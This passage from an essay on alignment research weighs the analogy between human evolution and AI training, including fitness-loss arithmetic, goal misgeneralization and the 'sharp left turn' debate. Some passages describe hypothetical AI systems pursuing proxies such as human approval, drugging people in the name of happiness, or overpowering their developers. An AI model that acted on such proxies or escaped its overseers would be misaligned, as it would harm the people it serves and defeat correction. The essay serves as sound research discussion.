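Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a well-known version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022. Developers train a network by adjusting it to reduce a loss function, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Yudkowsky treats inclusive fitness as the loss function of human evolution, and a very exact and simple one, but points out that humans did not come to pursue it. He expects the same from AI, because the first solutions that a limited search finds will behave well in training without aiming at the objective.

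Yudkowsky also argues that human behaviour diverged from fitness only when contraception and other technology arrived rapidly and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. This was much later than the start of farming, which came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability. An AI system might likewise behave well through many gains in ability and then fail in several ways at once.

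The timing is roughly right, although families began to shrink long before modern contraception. Farming also changed what people ate and how they lived, yet farming populations grew. This suggests that a large change in conditions makes drives much worse guides to fitness only if it breaks the particular links they depend on.

Yudkowsky argues that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do, because feedback corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects goals. An animal with a false belief about where the river is will soon go thirsty, so learning or selection tends to correct the error. But nothing corrects a goal that matches fitness in every familiar situation, even if that goal would serve fitness badly in new ones.

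This argument combines the two explanations. If the old links between drives and fitness failed when technology arrived, the drives had served fitness until then, which fits the generalization explanation. If selection kept whichever drives arose first, a drive aimed at fitness may have been too hard to evolve, which is closer to the complexity explanation.

The same mixture appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, considers why people evolved to like sweetness rather than nutritious food as such. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Genes could fairly easily build taste buds and connect them to an existing reward system. Connecting that reward to nutrition itself would have required genes for the concept of nutrition, for knowledge of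 how taste relates to it, and for linking that knowledge to appetite.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sugary and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but that a small difference between what they pursued and what was good for them became a large one when they invented fast food. In this version of the example, most of the harm comes from the change in conditions.

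The book also uses the sweetener sucralose as an example of a surprising result of human drives. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that where food is plentiful, sucralose may increase people's fitness by replacing sugar that would have made them obese. This is a fair objection to the example, since well-fed people don't need the missing calories.

Soares has argued separately that people don't value fitness itself. Suppose someone offered to kill a person and turn their atoms into a being that would spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness should accept, but almost everyone would refuse. Parents would probably also keep loving their children if the children could somehow live without genomes.

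These thought experiments show what people want, but not how many descendants those wants produce. An animal guided by a proxy that tracks fitness exactly would leave just as many descendants as one that aimed at fitness itself. Soares accepts that small changes to human psychology would be unlikely to raise fitness much, because selection would probably have made them already. People can therefore fail to aim at fitness even if their drives once served it almost perfectly.

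### How much of the loss is new?

To compare the explanations, it helps to split today's fitness loss into the part that already existed in ancestral conditions and the increase since. Ignoring effects on relatives, the loss is:

fitness loss = 1 − (offspring from following the drive ÷ offspring from the best available behaviour)

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Conditions | Offspring from best available behaviour | Offspring from following the drive | Fitness loss |
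|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| New | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.40 |

The present loss is 0.40. A loss of 0.02 already existed in ancestral conditions, so the shift accounts for the other 0.38. If following the drive had produced only 3.5 offspring in ancestral conditions, the earlier loss would have been 0.30, and the shift would account for only 0.10. A researcher who counted only present-day offspring would find a loss of 0.40 in both cases.

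The generalization explanation predicts a very small loss in the ancestral environment and a large increase in that loss, concentrated in situations that ancestors rarely or never met. *Genes did misalignment first* gives a typical example, that having sex outside the ancestral environment no longer amounts to passing on genes. The complexity explanation predicts a substantial loss even in the conditions where the drive evolved. It doesn't firmly predict how the loss will change in new conditions, because a crude drive might do worse there, about the same, or even better by luck.

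The result also depends on which alternatives count as available. A commenter on an essay by the writer Kaj Sotala pointed out that hardly any men become serial sperm donors, although this could give them far more children. If the best available behaviour today would give a man 50 children instead of 5, a man with 3 has a fitness loss of 0.94.

This helps to explain a dispute in *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, in which Jacob Cannell argues that humans are a great success by evolution's standard because there are now so many copies of human genes. Cannell measures how far human genes have spread, while fitness loss compares what people do with what they could have done. A population can grow enormously even if its members have far fewer offspring than they could. To divide the loss fairly between the two causes, researchers would have to judge what was available by the same standard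 before and after the shift.

A large increase in loss can come from an old fault that used to matter less. Suppose a drive leads to the best action in 49 situations out of 50 and to a complete loss in the other one. If all situations count equally, the average loss is 0.02. If the bad situation comes to make up two in five, the average loss rises to 0.40, even though the drive works as before. The shield-collecting agents failed in much the same way.

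Even a loss of 0.02 is large enough for selection to act on. Under the same simple assumptions as the mayfly calculation, a variant that avoided this loss would rise from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 455 generations, or roughly 11,000 years for humans. If the loss lasted much longer than that, perhaps no such variant arose, or it reduced fitness in some other way.

Fitness losses in ancestral conditions can come from complexity, from opponents such as cuckoos and deceptive orchids, or from evolutionary lag, as in the forest birds that accept cowbird eggs.

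Better behaviour can also require more resources than it brings in. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in the supplement that squirrels in a few studies failed to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were. A squirrel that hid nuts for the sake of its descendants would need a better memory too, and the extra brain tissue would use energy.

The same reasoning limits the complexity explanation. A dragonfly with a brain large enough to think about its descendants would need much more food and might fly badly. If it left fewer offspring as a result, the ordinary dragonfly, with its simple drives, would be fitter. Complexity would then explain why dragonflies don't think about fitness, but their simple drives would not be reducing it.

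### Does complexity return in the choice of proxy?

The split seems to favour the generalization explanation if the ancestral loss was small. But a defender of the complexity explanation can reply that many drives would have fitted the same ancestral conditions. Where sweet food is always nourishing, animals could do equally well by pursuing sweetness, nourishment or descendants. Selection can't separate drives that produce the same results, so the one that evolves may be the easiest to build. When conditions change, that drive fails where one that was harder to build would have kept working.

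The next table compares the drive in the earlier example with a hypothetical drive aimed at fitness itself, which has no loss in either set of conditions.

| Drive | Loss in ancestral conditions | Loss in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at sweetness | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Aimed at fitness | 0 | 0 |

Changing only the conditions raises the loss from pursuing sweetness by 0.38. Changing only the drive, under the new conditions, eliminates the entire loss of 0.40. Most of the loss therefore depends on both a proxy that can fail and a change that makes it fail, so attributing it to either one alone would be misleading.

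This is a good objection to treating the 0.38 as unrelated to complexity. But accepting it means giving up the complexity explanation's original claim that drives missed fitness from the start. Complexity would then explain which well-matched drive evolved, and the generalization explanation can include that without changing its predictions about when the loss appeared.

Selection might also fail to produce a drive aimed at fitness even if one were easy to build. Suppose several drives work equally well in ancestral conditions and the first to arise becomes established. The table shows the chance that the drive aimed at fitness arises first, both if it is as likely to arise as each rival and if it is 100 times less likely because it is harder to build.

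| Rival drives | Chance if equally easy to build | Chance if 100 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01% |

How much complexity mattered depends on how many other drives would have worked in the past. If there was only one, the difficulty of encoding fitness would have cut the chance of a drive for fitness evolving from even to very small, but with 99, a different drive would almost certainly have evolved even if fitness had been easy to encode. Nobody knows how many there were for human appetite or sexual desire.

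Evolution builds on what an animal already has, so the easiest drive to evolve isn't always the simplest. Taste was easy to connect to reward partly because a reward system already existed. Rappeport and Nitzan found that simple rules don't always do worse than complex ones in later generations.

A drive aimed at fitness would also have had to appear at the right time. In a comment on Sotala's essay, another reader argued that a mutation that made people care directly about inclusive fitness would have spread quickly, but that it was extremely unlikely and could have helped only once brains could represent the idea. By then the older drives were already in place. If they lost only 2 per cent of possible offspring, a perfect replacement could recover at most that 2 per cent, and less if it had drawbacks of its own. A small ancestral loss therefore also helps explain why selection did not produce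 a better drive.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, objects to describing the human case as a failure to generalize. A primate that invents condoms isn't extending its idea of fitness wrongly, because it never had such an idea guiding its behaviour. Soares distinguishes two ways for an AI system that seems to make people happy to go wrong:

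- It may pursue a mistaken concept of happiness, and eventually lock people in cells and drug them.
- It may have several unrelated goals that happen to balance out as helpful behaviour during training, and abandon that behaviour when the balance changes.

Soares compares human drives to the second case. A forager's liking for honey, for example, competes with fear of bee stings and reluctance to climb. Together these drives might lead the forager to eat about the right amount of honey. A supermarket removes the stings and the climb, so a person with the same drives eats too much.

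Several readers defended the term "misgeneralization". Steven Byrnes uses "generalization" for whatever a trained system does in new situations, and "mis" for behaviour that its programmers didn't want. A system can misgeneralize in this sense without having any concept of the intended goal. Another reader used "goal" to mean only a description that fits a system's behaviour, as when people say that the CoinRun agent goes right.

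The generalization explanation needs only this broader meaning, since it compares the results of behaviour before and after a shift. Soares's distinction still matters for repairs, because developers would have to correct the content of a mistaken concept, whereas fixing an accidental balance would require making the system care about one thing in particular. Teaching the system what people mean by happiness might do neither, because the system can understand the concept without pursuing it.

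### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, argues that selection never trained humans on one constant objective. Sotala imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and prefers light ones. The moths' colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark variant. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

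| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder selects for light colour, and the fitness figures measure how strongly. Sotala argues that the same holds when birds do the selecting. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. On this view, selection favoured one colour and then the other, and "fitness" was only a name for whichever it favoured at the time. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this, arguing that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions. Biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

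Selection doesn't always raise a population's average fitness. In Sotala's example, bushes that evolve trunks replace those that don't because they gain light by shading their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all have less energy for fruit. Some bacteria go through a cycle in which they evolve a toxin and its antidote, lose the toxin once all their surviving rivals are immune, and then lose the antidote, which leaves them vulnerable to the toxin again.

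Critics replied that selection favoured light and dark moths for the same reason, which is that each survived and reproduced better in the surroundings of its time. A breeder's preference for a colour determines which moths reproduce, but in the wild the surroundings determine this, and the population's colour follows. A single rule, such as being dark on sooty trees and light on clean ones, could also cover both periods.

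This reply is enough to preserve the distinction between fitness being hard to encode and conditions having changed. Fitness loss compares behaviours in the same situation, so the best behaviour can differ between situations. It also compares an individual's own alternatives, so a tree that does better with a trunk than without one loses no fitness by growing it, even if the whole forest produces less fruit. When conditions keep changing faster than a population can evolve, the resulting ancestral fitness loss comes from lag rather than complexity.

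Sotala also doubts that contraception broke a close link between sex and children. Some foragers limited their families through infanticide or neglect, and they often raised fewer children than farmers, whose children's work was more valuable. On this account, people evolved to weigh children against many other wants and still do. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children. An AI system trained on one steady goal might therefore keep it even more reliably than people have kept their mixture of wants.

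The evidence on infanticide counts against the idea that sexual desire alone once ensured descendants. But as another comment on the essay notes, forager societies didn't have the below-replacement fertility now common in rich countries. People can want the same things, and even weigh them the same way, while the effect on reproduction changes.

In later discussion, Sotala accepted that behaviour can outlive its original usefulness, and rejected only the stronger claim that the human case shows that AI systems will diverge catastrophically from their intended goals. This distinction is reasonable, because the human case does not show how far a different kind of system is likely to diverge.

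### Is the modern human the same trained system?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects to the comparison on other grounds. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Supporters often point to humans, who evolved slowly and then built a technological civilisation in a few thousand years.

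Pope attributes that leap to a peculiarity of evolution. Selection changes genes once a generation, while a brain learns throughout life. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, but death erases nearly all of what it learned. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Pope estimates that even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't normally discard so much learning, so Pope sees no similar source of sudden progress for an AI system.

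Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which received no further training after the coin moved, modern people learn their habits and tastes in modern surroundings. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. In each, the brain learns from its own reward signals, such as the pleasure of eating, none of which measures fitness. Pope thinks this two-level process makes a gap between human values and fitness easy to predict, and that the gap is weak evidence about AI.

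Pope's objection is stronger for acquired tastes, such as a liking for a brand of toffee, than for inherited responses, such as a gull chick's pecking at red rods or a mayfly's attraction to asphalt. Human reward signals evolved in ancestral conditions and now operate in new ones, so they can fail to generalize even if each person's habits are new. Part of the increase in fitness loss may come from inherited signals and part from what people learn through them.

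Yudkowsky anticipated objections based on differences between evolution and AI training. Human evolution is the only observed case of an optimising process producing a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks sceptics give it too little weight. But a single case makes it hard to tell which of its features caused the result.

In a later exchange, Pope put the disagreement about the sharp left turn in terms of probability. How far the human case should change anyone's opinion depends on this ratio:

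new odds = old odds × (chance of the human result if a general tendency exists ÷ chance of it if none exists)

Pope thinks that evolution's peculiarities made the human result almost certain, whether or not there is a general tendency. If so, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the human case should not change the odds of a general tendency. Someone who thinks those peculiarities alone would have produced the result only half the time should double those odds. The dispute is therefore about how completely the two-level process explains what happened to humans.

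Another reply is that developers also train each new AI model afresh, on different data and with different methods, so a series of separate training runs doesn't guarantee safety. Pope answers that a system's goals must come from its training conditions, which developers control. That control helps only as far as developers can predict what those conditions will produce.

### Implications for training AI

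If the complexity explanation is right and applies to AI, a system that can't represent the intended goal should make mistakes in ordinary training situations. Developers could find many of these mistakes with ordinary tests, and systems with richer concepts should make fewer. Language models have an advantage over early primates because they already have many human concepts from text. Developers would still have to make the system pursue the concept it already understands, which is the problem Soares describes.

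If the generalization explanation is right, ordinary tests could be falsely reassuring. In the invented example, the drive achieves 98 per cent of the best possible result in ancestral conditions, and no one could tell from that score that it would later fall to 60 per cent. A more capable system might do worse, because it would have more options that its training never covered. Developers would need training situations in which pursuing the intended goal requires different actions from pursuing its likely proxies.

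Ordinary data may contain few situations in which similar goals lead to different behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the data used to train language models fit both "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". Examples in which users approve of bad help could separate these goals.

In a 2025 defence of the book, Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, describes the problem as overfitting. More data would reduce the random noise that a system learns, but not the biases in how people collect or judge the data. If slaveholders trained a system on their own approval, for example, it would learn to defend slavery. Such biases make the training objective itself wrong, so broader testing alone would not remove them.

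In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that developers have advantages over evolution. They can test a system in a wide range of deliberately difficult situations, shape its behaviour in detail and partly inspect how it works inside. These advantages are especially valuable if the generalization explanation is right. A defender of the book replied that the comparison with evolution shows only that training and goals are related in complicated ways. The book's pessimism also depends on the claims that some faults are hard to detect and hard to repair.

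The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers a comparison with selective breeding. He thinks that if careful people continually bred humans for friendliness, the method would plausibly keep working until the bred humans were far more capable than people today. Selective breeding is closer to AI development than natural selection is, because breeders can watch for problems and change what they select. However, the comparison leaves out a final shift in which the AI system gains much more power than it had in any test. Yudkowsky argues that a system may first be able to overpower its developers when it is already dangerous, and that training against this behaviour in a toy setting may not carry over.

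If training tends to produce whichever proxy is easiest to build, developers might also try to make the intended goal easier to learn than the alternatives, for instance by teaching the relevant concept before giving any reward. Two systems could then score equally well in training but behave differently later because they started with different concepts.

The explanations also bear on whether many AI systems would be safer than one. Cannell expects many systems to share power and thinks their departures from human interests would largely cancel out, but accepts that a single system taking over would be much more dangerous. The departures can cancel out only if the systems err in different directions. If similar training leads them all to the same proxy, they will tend to fail together when conditions change.
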